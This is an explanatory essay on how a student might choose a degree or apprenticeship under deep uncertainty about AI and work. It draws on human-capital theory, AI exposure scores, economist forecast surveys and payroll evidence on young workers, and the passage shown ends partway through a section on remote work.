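# Career and education decisions under deep uncertainty about AI and work

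## The decision and why its uncertainty is deep

People choose a degree, an apprenticeship or an occupation years before they find out what the work will pay. A common approach is to forecast which occupations will grow and train for one of them. Artificial intelligence has made such forecasts harder, because economists and AI researchers disagree about which work it will take over, how soon, and how pay will change in the occupations it affects. Decision making under deep uncertainty, a field that developed around long-range public policy, studies how to choose when no forecast is reliable enough to depend on. Its ideas also apply to personal choices, though a person has fewer ways to hedge than a government does.

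An 18-year-old in 2026 might have places on a computing degree, a nursing degree and a broad quantitative degree (mathematics, statistics and some economics), as well as an offer of an electrician's apprenticeship from a local firm. A few years ago the computing degree might have looked like the safe choice. In *Job Anxiety in Post-Secondary Computer Science Students Caused by Artificial Intelligence* (2026), one student remembers thinking it "a pretty useful, pretty secure major", then leaning towards quantum computing as entry-level jobs grew scarcer. Others turned to further programmes in biology, statistics or economics as a fallback. One had moved from software engineering to cybersecurity, believing AI was worse at it. All of them were guessing, although they knew more about computers than most 18-year-olds do.

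### Education as an investment

Economists treat a choice like hers as an investment in which she gives up time and money now in return for higher earnings and other benefits later. Becker (1975) set out the standard version in *Investment in Human Capital*. Economists call the skills she ends up with human capital, and the time and money she puts in are her skill investment. Her costs include both tuition and the wages she could have earned in the meantime. This gives the apprenticeship an initial advantage, since it pays her while she trains.

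To compare paths whose costs and rewards fall in different years, Becker converts each into a present value. In its usual form the sum is:

V = Y₀ + Y₁/(1 + i) + Y₂/(1 + i)² + … + Yₙ/(1 + i)ⁿ

Y is net earnings in a given year, meaning pay minus tuition, so it can be negative while she studies. The discount rate, i, reflects the interest that money in hand today could earn, and n is the last year of her working life. At a rate of 4 per cent, a dollar that arrives in ten years is worth about 68 cents today, and one that arrives in forty years about 21 cents. The gain from choosing one path over another is its present value minus the other's. Much of that gain usually comes from the earnings premium, the extra yearly pay that a qualification brings over the next best alternative.

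The arithmetic is easy, but the dates make the result uncertain. If she graduates in 2030 and works for 40 years, she retires in 2070. If her premium stays the same throughout and she discounts it at 4 per cent a year, about 59 per cent of its present value comes from after her tenth year of work, and so depends on a labour market from 2040 onwards that nobody has seen.

She also cannot easily get out of her investment. The owner of a flat in a declining town can sell it at a loss, but Becker calls human capital "a very illiquid asset", since its owner cannot sell it and lenders get little security from it. *Real options and human capital investment* (Jacobs, 2007) describes tuition and forgone wages as sunk costs because no sale can recover them. Jacobs also doubts that insurance against a poor return will appear, because people influence their own earnings, and a graduate with a guaranteed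 income would have less reason to look for well-paid work. Diversification is also hard, because one person can train properly for only one occupation, or perhaps two, whereas a saver can hold shares in hundreds of companies.

How much a wrong guess hurts her depends partly on how widely she can use her skills. General skills are useful in many occupations or firms, and specific skills in only one or a few. A skill can also be specific to an occupation but general across employers. Almost any hospital can use a nurse's training, for example, and an electrician can change employers more easily than occupations. The quantitative degree is the most general of her four options, though it doesn't prepare her for a particular job when she graduates.

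Career choices were deeply uncertain long before AI. Becker quotes the Victorian economist Alfred Marshall, who observed that nearly a generation passes between parents' choice of a skilled trade for their child and the full reward of that choice, and that changes even the shrewdest could not foresee may transform the trade in the meantime. With AI, people also disagree about how the change itself works.

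### Risk, ambiguity and deep uncertainty

The present-value formula needs a figure for every future year, and some of those figures are much easier to defend than others. In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, which people can calculate, from uncertainty, which they cannot. Under risk, the chooser knows the possible outcomes and their probabilities. The chance of dropping out of a course is fairly close to a risk in this sense. Jacobs gives drop-out rates in higher education of around 20 to 60 per cent across Western countries, and a university with long records can calculate the rate for its own courses.

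Under ambiguity, she can list the outcomes but does not know their probabilities. The textbook case is drawing a ball from an urn that holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. She faces roughly the same kind of uncertainty about whether a government will tighten student loan terms before she graduates.

Deep uncertainty goes further. Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, a study for the American research institute RAND, defined it as a situation in which analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, one or more of the following:

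- which models describe how the main forces at work will shape the future;
- what probabilities to attach to the uncertain quantities in those models;
- how to value the possible outcomes.

Any one of these is enough to make uncertainty deep. *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*, RAND's current introduction to the subject, keeps the same definition. It contrasts its methods with "predict-then-act", in which planners settle on a forecast and then choose the best action for it. Most career advice that starts from a list of growing occupations takes this approach.

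The student can look up the fees, the length of each course and what an apprentice earns. But her uncertainty about what the skills will be worth afterwards meets all three parts of RAND's definition of deep uncertainty. Of the three, the disagreement about models is probably the hardest for an outsider to see.

### From tasks to jobs

A task is a single piece of work, such as reconciling an account or testing a circuit. A job is a bundle of tasks. An occupation covers many jobs with different mixes of tasks, as *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026) points out. In *Beyond Job Displacement*, Autor and Thompson (2026) give the example of a plumber, who has to fix pipes but also diagnose the fault, estimate the cost, order supplies and explain the problem to the customer. AI may do one of these tasks well and another badly.

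An AI exposure score summarises how much AI overlaps with an occupation's tasks. The most widely cited set of scores dates from 2023. *AI Exposure Scores* (Lund, Euyang and colleagues, 2026) explains that this set counts a task as exposed if a language model would at least halve the time it takes without lowering the quality. The scores therefore describe what a tool could do, and don't predict whether any employer will use it or whether anyone will lose a job.

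The scores also depend on who or what assigns them. Lund and colleagues describe a replication in which three newer AI models applied the 2023 rubric and produced average exposures that differed 3.6-fold. A better rubric may reduce this disagreement. In *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026), different AI raters ranked 894 occupations almost identically, with correlations of about 0.97. But raters can agree on a score that measures the wrong thing. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (Steele and Cruz, 2026) compares exposure measures built on different assumptions. Telemarketers rank highest on one, genetic counsellors on another, and wastewater treatment operators on a third, which relies on patents.

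Even a perfect score would not settle what happens to an occupation. The simplest possibility is substitution: AI does a task in place of a person, and if nothing else changes the employer needs fewer hours of human work. But the same technology can make the remaining human work more valuable. Economists call this complementarity, and Steele and Cruz illustrate it with an office that produces reports from software (A) and analysts' time (H):

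Y = [0.5A^ρ + 0.5H^ρ]^(1/ρ)

The parameter ρ sets how easily one input replaces the other. The office starts with ten units each of analyst time and software and produces ten reports, and then AI doubles the power of the software. If software is a poor substitute for analysts (ρ = −1), output rises to about 13.3. However powerful the software became, output could not exceed 20 without more analyst time, so the analysts are the bottleneck and their hours become more valuable. If software replaces analysts easily (ρ = 0.8), output rises to about 14.8, and the office could dismiss every analyst and still produce about 8.4 reports. The two offices would look much alike from outside in the first year, because both would have bought better software and increased their output.

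When automation makes a product cheaper, customers may also buy more of it, sometimes so much more that the industry hires. Bessen (2019) gives a formula for this in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*. If competition passes the savings on to customers, a 1 per cent rise in output per worker changes employment by (ε − 1) per cent, where ε, the price elasticity of demand, is the percentage by which sales grow when the price falls by 1 per cent. Employment therefore grows if ε is above 1 and shrinks if it is below 1.

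Suppose AI doubles what each programmer produces and the price of software halves. Employers then need 50 per cent more programmers if customers buy three times as much software, but 40 per cent fewer if customers buy only a fifth more.

Better machines have been followed by both job growth and job losses in the same industries. Output per worker in American cotton textiles rose nearly thirtyfold during the nineteenth century, but consumption of cotton cloth rose a hundredfold, so employment grew. Later, once people had most of the cloth they wanted, employment fell. The broadwoven textile industry had over 300,000 production workers in 1958 and 16,000 in 2011. Bessen attributes some of the loss to trade, but most of the decline in manufacturing jobs to technology and changing demand. A student who knew only that machines were improving could not have told whether employment would grow or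 shrink. Bessen's model also assumes that machines help workers produce more. If AI came to do the whole job, employers would meet extra demand with more AI instead of more workers.

Pay and the number of jobs can also move in opposite directions. Autor and Thompson compare two kinds of American clerk whose work computers automated over about four decades. Accounting software took over filing and basic arithmetic, leaving accounting clerks with the harder reconciliations. Their wages rose by 39 per cent while their employment fell by 32 per cent. For inventory clerks, scanners and stock systems took over the skilled work of tracking and pricing, leaving the counting and shelving, which more people could do. Their employment rose by 175 per cent while their wages fell by 13 per cent. Across 303 occupations between 1980 and 2018, Autor and Thompson found the same tendency, alongside a more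 familiar one in which occupations that lose tasks lose both jobs and pay. The number of jobs in an occupation and their pay therefore need separate forecasts, and a single exposure score provides neither.

There is also disagreement about how easily employers can split a job into separate tasks. *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle* (Garicano, Li and Wu, 2026) argues that when a firm can give one task to AI and leave the rest to a person, the job narrows, and employment may fall if demand for the product does not respond much to price. When the tasks have to stay together, AI improves the work but a person still does the job. Nursing seems to be the second kind of job, because the nurse who gives a drug also watches how the patient reacts. Programming could be either. A tool that helps each worker may still reduce hiring. *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (2026) raises this possibility for junior staff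 in particular, because they tend to get the simple tasks that AI already does well.

### Disputed odds and different values

Even if the student knew which of these models was right, she would still need to know how capable AI will become, and when. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that forecasts of human-level AI have moved earlier and closer together, but that informed people still disagree for substantive reasons and may continue to disagree until events settle the question. Some heads of leading AI laboratories have named dates between 2026 and 2029, before she would finish a four-year degree. Autor and Thompson describe two possible futures without choosing between them. In one, new kinds of expertise replace old ones, and the problem is moving people from the old work to the new. In the other, machines eliminate the market value of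 human expertise, so a career plan suited to the first future may be nearly worthless.

A decision theorist could object that she has to choose anyway, and that any choice implies some probabilities, so she might as well write them down and calculate. This may be a useful exercise, because it can show her which guess her decision depends on, but it doesn't give her better grounds for that guess. For example, she might find that computing beats nursing if she gives rapid automation a 30 per cent chance, but loses if she gives it 50.

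People also want different things from work. Steele and Cruz sort occupations by median pay and by an average of several exposure scores. Health-care practice, which includes nursing, has the most occupations that combine above-average pay with below-average exposure. Some skilled trades, such as plumbing and carpentry, offer the same combination without a bachelor's degree, while computing tends to pair high pay with high exposure. Steele and Cruz suggest that flexible people may like a well-paid field that keeps changing and that others will accept lower pay for stability, and they stop short of saying that nursing or an apprenticeship is the better choice. Becker's formula can include such tastes because it counts the money equivalent of "psychic" earnings, but the student has to decide on that money value herself, and her parents may choose a different one if they are helping to pay.

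How much pay matters to her may also change. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) draws on the philosopher L. A. Paul, who argued that some experiences change the preferences a person would use to judge them. Three years on hospital wards might make the student care less about pay, or much more. She could not predict which from a labour-market forecast, however accurate.

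A school or university faces the same unknowns, but it commits hundreds of students at once when it opens or closes a programme. It also changes slowly, because it has to hire teachers, write courses and win approval for them. And it can make a mistake that an individual student cannot. In the model in *Training for Obsolescence?* (2025), an education planner steers students towards a skill because AI makes it easier to teach, without allowing for AI also doing that work in the labour market and pushing down its pay. But a school can spread its risk by running computing, nursing, electrical and quantitative courses side by side. If one goes wrong, the school loses only part of its investment, though the students on that course lose much more of theirs.

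## How far forecasts of AI's effect on work disagree

In 2025 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, suggested that AI could push unemployment to between 10 and 20 per cent within five years. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) cites his forecast alongside much lower ones. Business executives expected a far smaller effect, according to *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, February 2026), which reports a survey of nearly 6,000 of them in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. On average, they expected AI to cut employment at their own firms by 0.7 per cent over three years, while employees expected a rise of 0.5 per cent.

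Forecasts from the investment bank Goldman Sachs fall somewhere in between. On 22 October 2026, its economist Joseph Briggs forecast that AI could displace up to 9 per cent of workers, and that slower hiring would reduce employment by another 3 per cent (Lichtenberg, 2026, *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*). In August 2025 he had put displacement at 6 to 7 per cent, within a range of 3 to 14 per cent. Both estimates assume that AI eventually raises productivity by 15 per cent.

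These numbers differ partly because they measure different things. An unemployment rate counts people who are out of work and looking for it at one moment. Goldman's 9 per cent is about 15 million workers over a decade, many of whom would find other jobs. The executives predicted the net change at existing firms, which leaves out any jobs at new firms that AI helps to create. Even so, Amodei and the executives can hardly both be right about the next few years.

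Labour market data do not yet show which of these forecasts is right. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong*, reports that Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, wrote in July 2026 that he saw no significant effect of AI on American employment so far. The headline overstates this evidence, because Amodei's five-year forecast runs until 2030. Briggs also argues that firms tend to automate during downturns. In 25 occupations disrupted by earlier technologies, employment fell by an extra 4 per cent over five years for each percentage point rise in national unemployment. If AI follows the same pattern, a stable job market in a growing economy is only weak evidence that AI will have little effect on work.

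### What economists and AI experts expect

Karger and colleagues collected answers to the same questions from 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and think tanks, 38 "superforecasters" (people with a proven record of accurate prediction) and 401 members of the public. The Forecasting Research Institute and the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago ran the survey jointly from October 2025 to February 2026. The questions took eight hours on average, and only about 3 per cent of the invited experts finished them. Only two of the 69 economists came from the list of famous economists the organisers had hoped to include.

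Respondents first judged how far AI would have advanced by the end of 2030. They chose between three scenarios:

- **Slow:** AI handles about half of the freelance programming jobs that would take an experienced person a day. It writes good literature reviews but rarely finds new solutions to hard problems.
- **Moderate:** AI handles almost all freelance programming jobs of up to five days and could replace nearly all of a company's customer-service staff. Robots unload a dishwasher as fast as most people, and cars drive themselves anywhere a person could.
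- **Rapid:** No freelance programmer, paralegal or bookkeeper can outperform AI. Research that used to take years takes days, weeks or months, and household robots fix the plumbing.

A capability counts only if AI can match a professional's reliability at the same cost or less. Adoption is not required, so an AI system that met this standard for a paralegal's work would count even if no law firm used it.

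Economists gave the slow scenario an average probability of 39 per cent, the moderate one 47 and the rapid one 14. Superforecasters expected slightly slower progress, giving 45 per cent to the slow scenario and 13 to the rapid one. The AI experts gave moderate and rapid progress a combined 62 per cent, compared with the economists' 61.

The main labour-market question was about the participation rate, the share of people aged 16 and over who have a job or are looking for one. In the United States, the rate was 62.6 per cent in January 2025. The table gives each group's median forecast, first based on its own view of AI progress and then assuming the rapid scenario comes true.

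| Group | 2030, own view | 2030, rapid | 2050, own view | 2050, rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 61% | 59% | 58% | 55% |
| AI experts | 61% | 60% | 60% | 54% |
| Superforecasters | 62% | 59% | 58% | 55% |
| Public | 62% | 61% | 60% | 58% |

The groups never differ by more than about four points. Some of the fall would happen without AI, because the population is ageing. Even under the slow scenario, economists expect participation to fall to 59.2 per cent in 2050, so AI accounts for roughly four points, or about 10 million people, of the drop to 55 per cent.

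The ranges around these medians are much wider. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's public summary of the survey, puts economists' 80 per cent interval for 2050 under the rapid scenario at 45.5 to 61 per cent, a difference of some 42 million people at today's adult population. The ends of that interval are the medians of the economists' own low and high figures. Karger and colleagues also pooled the forecasts to include differences between economists, which gave a wider interval of 44.8 to 64.7 per cent. The pooled intervals for 2030 are 56.9 to 65.2 per cent on the economists' own view of progress and 53.1 to 64.4 per cent under the rapid scenario.

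The 2050 median is fairly sensitive to how the responses are weighted. The sample had too many junior and European economists, so Karger and colleagues gave the others more weight. Without that correction, the economists' median for the rapid scenario would be 58 per cent instead of 55.

Even with rapid AI progress, economists expect unemployment of only 6 per cent in both 2030 and 2050. For workers aged 20 to 24, whom the student will soon join, they expect 11 per cent in 2030, compared with 9.5 per cent under the rate of progress they think likely. They most often cited slow adoption as the reason for such small effects. Electricity, cars and personal computers all took decades to show up in productivity. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that the survey's prominent display of historical data may also have anchored the forecasts to the past.

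### Speed of progress or economic effects

People might disagree about jobs because they disagree about how fast AI will improve. Cunningham (2025) took this view. Karger and colleagues tested it with the law of total variance:

Var(Y) = E[Var(Y | S)] + Var(E[Y | S])

Y is participation in a given year, and S is the scenario, with the slow and moderate scenarios merged. The first term is the average spread of outcomes within a scenario. The second is the spread between the scenarios' average outcomes. Karger and colleagues then split each term into individual economists' uncertainty about their own forecasts and disagreement among economists.

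In forecasts of labour force participation in 2050, disagreement between economists about what would happen within a given AI scenario accounts for 39.7 per cent of the total variance. Disagreement about how likely each scenario is accounts for 0.2 per cent. Individual economists' own uncertainty within a scenario accounts for another 56.7 per cent. Karger and colleagues conclude that economists disagree mainly about what capable AI would do to the economy, and much less about when it will arrive.

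The second figure is so small because the economists expect participation in 2050 to be only about 4 percentage points lower under rapid progress than under slow progress. A quarter of them gave the rapid scenario a probability of less than 7 per cent, and another quarter gave it 20 per cent or more. Raising the probability from 7 to 20 per cent lowers expected participation by only about half a point, compared with a 15-point interval within the scenario.

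The result has limits, some of which Karger and colleagues point out. Each scenario bundles coding, research and robotics together, so two economists could accept "rapid" progress but imagine different AI capabilities. Some of their apparent disagreement about economics would then be about AI. The sample may also have missed the people who expect the most extreme progress. I would still give the finding some weight for the student, because it suggests that following every new model closely could leave her almost as unsure about jobs.

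### What AI had already done by December 2026

The survey closed in February 2026, and AI has since passed some of the milestones in its scenarios. Models now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, which is roughly the slow scenario's standard for programming. Some projects done with AI would have taken a person well over five days. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026), the programmer Jarred Sumner describes converting about 535,000 lines of code to another language in 11 days while supervising Anthropic's model Claude. This was one expert working on one well-defined project, whereas the moderate scenario requires AI to handle almost all freelance jobs of up to five days.

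In mathematics, AI has gone beyond the slow scenario. The Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems, was proved with AI in November 2026. A month earlier, the AI company OpenAI had released 722 manuscripts with solutions to, or progress on, 372 problems, as Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (October 2026). This work is closer to the rapid scenario's description of research, though that scenario also includes new materials and cancer cures.

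These advances are all in software and mathematics, so they are poor evidence about household robots or cars that can drive anywhere, which the moderate scenario also includes. The 39 per cent that economists gave to slow progress now looks too high for work done on a computer, but slow progress in robotics could still make the slow scenario the best overall match in 2030.

Expecting faster AI progress may not change job forecasts much. Karger and colleagues compared their results with those of a separate expert panel from February 2026, which gave the rapid scenario a higher probability but made similar economic forecasts.

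### Later panels of economists

Economists' answers since then depend heavily on the question. The Clark Center's *AI, Jobs, and Education. What Next?* (2026) reports a May poll of prominent American economists by a University of Chicago research centre. Almost two-thirds were uncertain whether AI would substantially raise unemployment in advanced countries over ten years, while 9 per cent agreed that it would and a quarter disagreed. Far more, 69 per cent, agreed that the returns to education would become more uncertain. Erik Hurst, a panel member, noted in his response that technologies that displace labour have historically lowered participation rather than raised unemployment. If so, the unemployment rate could stay steady even if AI displaced many workers.

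In July hundreds of economists signed an open letter warning that AI might bring "large-scale job displacement", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Economists warn of AI’s impacts on economy, jobs*. The same month Indeed Hiring Lab (2026), the research arm of the job site Indeed, surveyed 120 economists and labour-market experts about the year ahead. Of those who answered the question on AI and employment, 52 per cent expected AI to be a drag on employment, 35 per cent expected a net gain and 13 per cent expected no effect. When the panel named the occupations that AI would shrink most and expand most, software development came near the top of both lists. No individual put the same occupation on both lists, so the experts disagreed with each other about software development, which makes the decision harder for anyone with an offer to study computing.

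The most recent panel is also one of the more optimistic. Economists surveyed by the Financial Times in October 2026 expected AI to lift growth over the next ten years, including in large economies outside the United States and China, without causing mass unemployment, according to *金融時報調查* (2026) from the Taiwanese outlet 三立新聞網. *AI经济增长的赢家，可能不只有中美* (2026), from the Chinese portal 新浪网, puts the number of economists at 94. The July letter warned of what could happen, while the panel forecast what it thought likely, so the two don't strictly contradict each other, though a student who reads only the headlines could easily think that economists had changed their minds in three months.

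### How researchers build exposure scores

The student cannot tell from national forecasts which of her four options to choose. Judith Chevalier, a Yale economist on the Clark Center panel, agreed that AI would reduce the earnings potential of many high-skilled workers but found it "tricky to tell WHICH workers". AI exposure scores are the most common way of trying to identify them.

Most forecasts start with O*NET, a US government database that breaks occupations down into tasks, activities and abilities. Researchers rate each item for how well AI could do it, or for how often people already use AI for it, then average the ratings for each occupation. Steele and Cruz's comparison of six earlier models with their own shows how much judgement this process involves.

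Steele and Cruz began with 1.9 million queries to Claude from one week in August 2025, which Anthropic had matched to 17,659 tasks. About 85 per cent of the tasks had no queries at all. They assumed that AI could do 80 per cent of the work in the most heavily queried tasks, 50 to 70 per cent in the next groups and 5 per cent in tasks with no queries. For a small set of popular tasks, mostly in teaching, counselling and scholarly writing, they lowered the figure to 40 per cent because people more often used Claude for help than handed the work over to it.

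An occupation with 20 tasks, two of them in the most heavily queried group and 18 with no queries, would have a Claude score of (2 × 80 + 18 × 5)/20, or 12.5 per cent. The queries are real data, but the 80 and 5 per cent are assumptions. Steele and Cruz averaged the Claude score with a second score from ChatGPT. They had ChatGPT data on only 41 broad activities, so the ChatGPT scores barely vary between occupations, and most of the variation in the combined ranking comes from the Claude scores.

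The other models use different evidence. Frey and Osborne (2017) tried to predict whether a machine could take over a whole occupation. Brynjolfsson and colleagues (2018) looked at machine learning in general, Webb (2020) at patents, and Felten and colleagues (2021) at human abilities. Eloundou and colleagues (2024) produced the widely used scores that date from 2023. Steele and Cruz use the scores for how fully a language model could automate each task, rather than the better-known scores for time saved.

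| Model | Main input | Relation to pay | Most exposed occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frey and Osborne | Researchers' verdicts on 70 occupations, extended to 702 by a statistical model | Strongly negative | Telemarketer |
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Online workers' ratings of 2,069 activities on a 23-item rubric | None | Mechanical drafter |
| Webb | Overlap between the wording of AI patents and of job tasks | Positive | Wastewater treatment operator |
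| Felten and colleagues | 2,000 people's views on whether ten AI applications could be used for 52 abilities | Strongest positive | Genetic counsellor |
| Eloundou and colleagues | GPT-4's ratings of about 19,000 tasks | Positive | Telephone operator |
| Steele and Cruz | Queries to Claude and ChatGPT | Positive | Database warehouse specialist |

The seventh model, by Massenkoff and McCrory (2026), combines Claude queries with the ratings of Eloundou and colleagues. Its scores correlate at 0.89 with Steele and Cruz's own, which is unsurprising because both use Claude data from the same year. Felten and colleagues asked people about abilities, while Eloundou and colleagues asked a language model about tasks, but their scores also agree fairly well. The three oldest models have very little in common with each other or with the later ones.

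Frey and Osborne's scores and those of Felten and colleagues link pay to exposure in opposite ways because they rest on opposite assumptions about what is hard to automate. Frey and Osborne treated social skill, creativity and dexterity as barriers to automation. Well-paid work tends to need more social skill and creativity, so it looks safe, while routine clerical and manual work looks exposed. In Felten and colleagues' model, AI threatens verbal and explanatory abilities, so lawyers and teachers are among the most exposed. A school counsellor using Frey and Osborne's scores would tell a student that more education makes her safer, while one using Felten and colleagues' scores would warn her about many graduate jobs.

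### Averaging the scores

Steele and Cruz deal with the disagreement by putting the scores on a common scale and averaging five models. They exclude Massenkoff and McCrory's model because it overlaps with their own data, and Frey and Osborne's because its results are so different from the rest. They then rank 863 occupations by this average and by median pay in 2022, and split each ranking at its midpoint to form four groups. The group with above-median pay and below-median exposure is the most attractive for someone who wants security.

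Health-care practice, which includes pharmacists, sonographers and physical therapists, has more well-paid, low-exposure occupations than any other field. Nursing aides and medical assistants also have low exposure, but their pay is below the median. Occupations that usually need a bachelor's degree have the highest average exposure. The largest share of well-paid, low-exposure occupations is one step below, at the level of skilled trades and two-year degrees.

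The count treats every occupation equally, however many people work in it, so "most occupations" doesn't mean "most jobs". A field with many specialities, such as medicine, can come first partly because O*NET lists it in such detail. This is no reason to dismiss the result for nurses.

A bigger question is whether averaging removes the errors that matter. Suppose each of m models measures the same true exposure with an error of variance σ², and the errors of any two models have correlation ρ. The variance of the average's error is then:

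σ²[1 + (m − 1)ρ]/m

Averaging five models reduces the typical error by 55 per cent if their errors are independent, but by only 23 per cent if the correlation between errors is 0.5. At that correlation, adding more models could never reduce it by more than about 29 per cent. Nobody knows the real correlation, but it is probably well above zero, because all five models use O*NET's description of work and three of them concentrate on tasks or abilities that suit chatbots and similar software. If robots improved quickly, those three would all understate the exposure of electricians and nurses. Steele and Cruz's query data predate a marked improvement in early 2026 in Claude's ability to write code on its own, so they may understate the exposure of programmers.

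The formula also assumes that the models all measure the same thing. Webb measures what inventors patent, Felten and colleagues measure what people think AI could help with, and Steele and Cruz measure what users already ask chatbots to do, so the measures can disagree about an occupation without any of them being wrong. An occupation that scores very high on one measure and very low on another can have the same average as one with middling scores on all of them, although the first is much harder to judge. Steele and Cruz found that leaving out the older models changes the averages for broad types of work only slightly. This is reassuring about the choice of models, but the remaining ones could still share an error. Their online tool also shows the separate scores, and the spread between them is probably as useful to the student as the average.

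Low exposure to AI also doesn't mean that an occupation will grow. Karger and colleagues asked economists which occupations would grow by 2030 and found no relationship between their answers and the exposure scores of Eloundou and colleagues. The economists put health professionals among the most likely to grow. Indeed's panel expected nursing to be one of the two fastest-growing fields over the next year, partly because such workers are already scarce.

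The evidence on the apprenticeship is less consistent. Many skilled trades fall into Steele and Cruz's well-paid, low-exposure group, but most economists in the larger survey expected blue-collar occupations as a whole to lose jobs by 2030. Under rapid progress, they expected the blue-collar share of the labour force to fall from about 13 per cent to 8 per cent by 2050. The blue-collar category also includes assemblers and machine operators, so these forecasts are at best a rough guide to an electrician's prospects.

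## What has happened to people entering work since 2022

Payroll records show how people a few years older than the student have fared since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The best-known analysis of these records is *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, by the Stanford researchers Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026). They first published it in August 2025 and have since extended it to June 2026. It uses data from ADP, the largest payroll provider in the United States, to follow a fixed set of firms that together employ between 3.5 and 5 million people full-time. It sorts occupations into fifths by AI exposure score.

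Total employment at these firms rose by about 6 per cent between November 2022 and June 2026, and by about 4 per cent in the most exposed fifth of occupations. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore find no evidence of economy-wide displacement. Their results differ for workers aged 22 to 25.

### A gap of 19 per cent

Young workers' employment fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10 per cent in the other three. For every 100 young workers in each group in 2022, there were 89 in the exposed group by June 2026 and 110 in the less exposed one. The shortfall is:

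1 − 89/110 ≈ 0.19

The 19 per cent is therefore a comparison with less exposed peers, and nearly half of it comes from growth that the exposed occupations missed. Someone who gives up on programming and becomes a nurse also widens the gap twice, because the exposed group shrinks and the less exposed group grows. Total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the sample fell by only 1.9 per cent.

Experienced workers show no comparable gap. In the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI, employment of people aged 35 to 49 grew by about 10 per cent. Base pay has barely diverged at any age, though the records exclude bonuses and shares.

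The 19 per cent figure is not directly comparable with the earlier headline estimates of 13 per cent in August 2025 and 16 per cent in the November 2025 version. Those came from a regression that adjusted for changes in each firm's overall employment, while the 19 per cent comes from a simpler measure without that adjustment. On the simpler measure, the gap grew from 15 per cent in July 2025 to 19 per cent eleven months later.

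The adjusted estimate is now less certain. Brynjolfsson and colleagues have improved how they match jobs to exposure scores and filled in missing occupations. After these changes, the original adjustment shows a fall for the most exposed fifth that is less than half as large as before and no longer statistically significant, while the next fifth still shows a fall of about 12 per cent. The adjustment matters because if the firms that employ many young programmers had a few bad years, the unadjusted gap would partly reflect that.

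The gap comes from firms hiring fewer young workers into exposed occupations since 2022. Young workers already in those occupations have not become more likely to leave or lose their jobs. In November, Irwin and Brown (2026) raised the possibility in *1m+ missing jobs* that AI is similarly slowing hiring across the whole American economy without raising unemployment.

### Where AI automates and where it assists

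If AI is responsible for the falls in employment, they should be largest where people delegate work to it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested this with Anthropic's data on Claude use, which separate queries that delegate a task from those in which the user works with the model. Asking for a finished program would be delegating, while asking for comments on a draft would be working with the model.

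Among 22- to 25-year-olds, employment growth was about 10 percentage points lower for each standard deviation increase in the use of AI to automate tasks. The effect shrinks with age and almost disappears for workers over 40. Using AI to assist with tasks shows no clear relationship with young workers' employment, but is associated with slightly faster growth for those over 40. Newer usage data show much the same pattern. Neither interest rates nor remote work would obviously produce this combination, so it is probably the study's best evidence that AI plays a part. The evidence still depends on one company's users and on Claude's sorting of their queries.

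### Interest rates and the pandemic

*Looking for the Ladder* (Iscenko and Curto Millet, 2026), a paper by two economists at Google, argues that the decline began too early for AI to have caused it. Job postings in the most exposed occupations peaked in March and April 2022, just as the US central bank started raising interest rates and more than six months before ChatGPT was released. Almost half of the fall among young software engineers and customer-service workers had happened by June 2023, two months before OpenAI launched a business version of ChatGPT.

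They also show how a general hiring freeze can look like discrimination against the young. Suppose an occupation has equal numbers of workers at every age from 22 to 65 and its employers hire nobody for a year. Everyone gets a year older and no new 22-year-olds arrive, so the 22-to-25 group shrinks by a quarter while the older groups stay the same size.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the occupations most sensitive to interest rates, such as construction, tend to have low AI exposure. Adjusting for this sensitivity leaves the gap between the most and least exposed fifths at about 18 points. Their measure of sensitivity predates 2020 and mainly reflects goods industries, so it may miss some of the effect on office work. A stronger reply is that the gap kept widening after rates had stabilised and begun to fall. In *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026), Brynjolfsson, Chandar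 and Chen accept that with firm-level controls the decline becomes notable only in 2024, and that other causes probably explain at least part of the earlier fall.

Government records show a similar trend. Tucker (2026), in *You're (not) Hired*, found that employment of 22- to 24-year-olds in the American industries most exposed to AI fell by 12 per cent in the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, but held steady in less exposed ones. Interest-rate policy might account for up to a quarter of the relative decline.

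Employers may have hired too many people during the pandemic and then corrected, but that should explain the decline only until about November 2022. By mid-2020, young workers' employment in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI had risen by about 13 points relative to the least exposed fifth. It has since fallen by about 30 points, and the earlier gain was already gone by November 2022.

Education is harder to rule out as an explanation. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjust for the share of graduates in each occupation, the difference falls from 18 points to 9. The pandemic may have left recent graduates less well prepared, in which case the smaller figure is closer to AI's effect. But AI may instead be best at what degrees teach, and the adjustment would then remove part of its effect.

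### Remote work

Software developers and management consultants rank near the top for both AI exposure and working from home, and electricians near the bottom for both. In *The Broken Ladder*, Lambert and Schindler (2026) report a correlation of 0.77 between the two rankings across 683 occupations. They argue that studies of AI exposure have partly been measuring remote work, which makes beginners harder to supervise and slower to learn.

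The data cover 243 million hires in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. In a regression that includes AI exposure but not remote work, each standard deviation of AI exposure is associated with a fall of 1.3 percentage points in the junior share of new hires. Adding remote work to the regression shrinks that fall to 0.4 points. The figure for remote work changes less, from 1.7 on its own to 1.4 when both are included.

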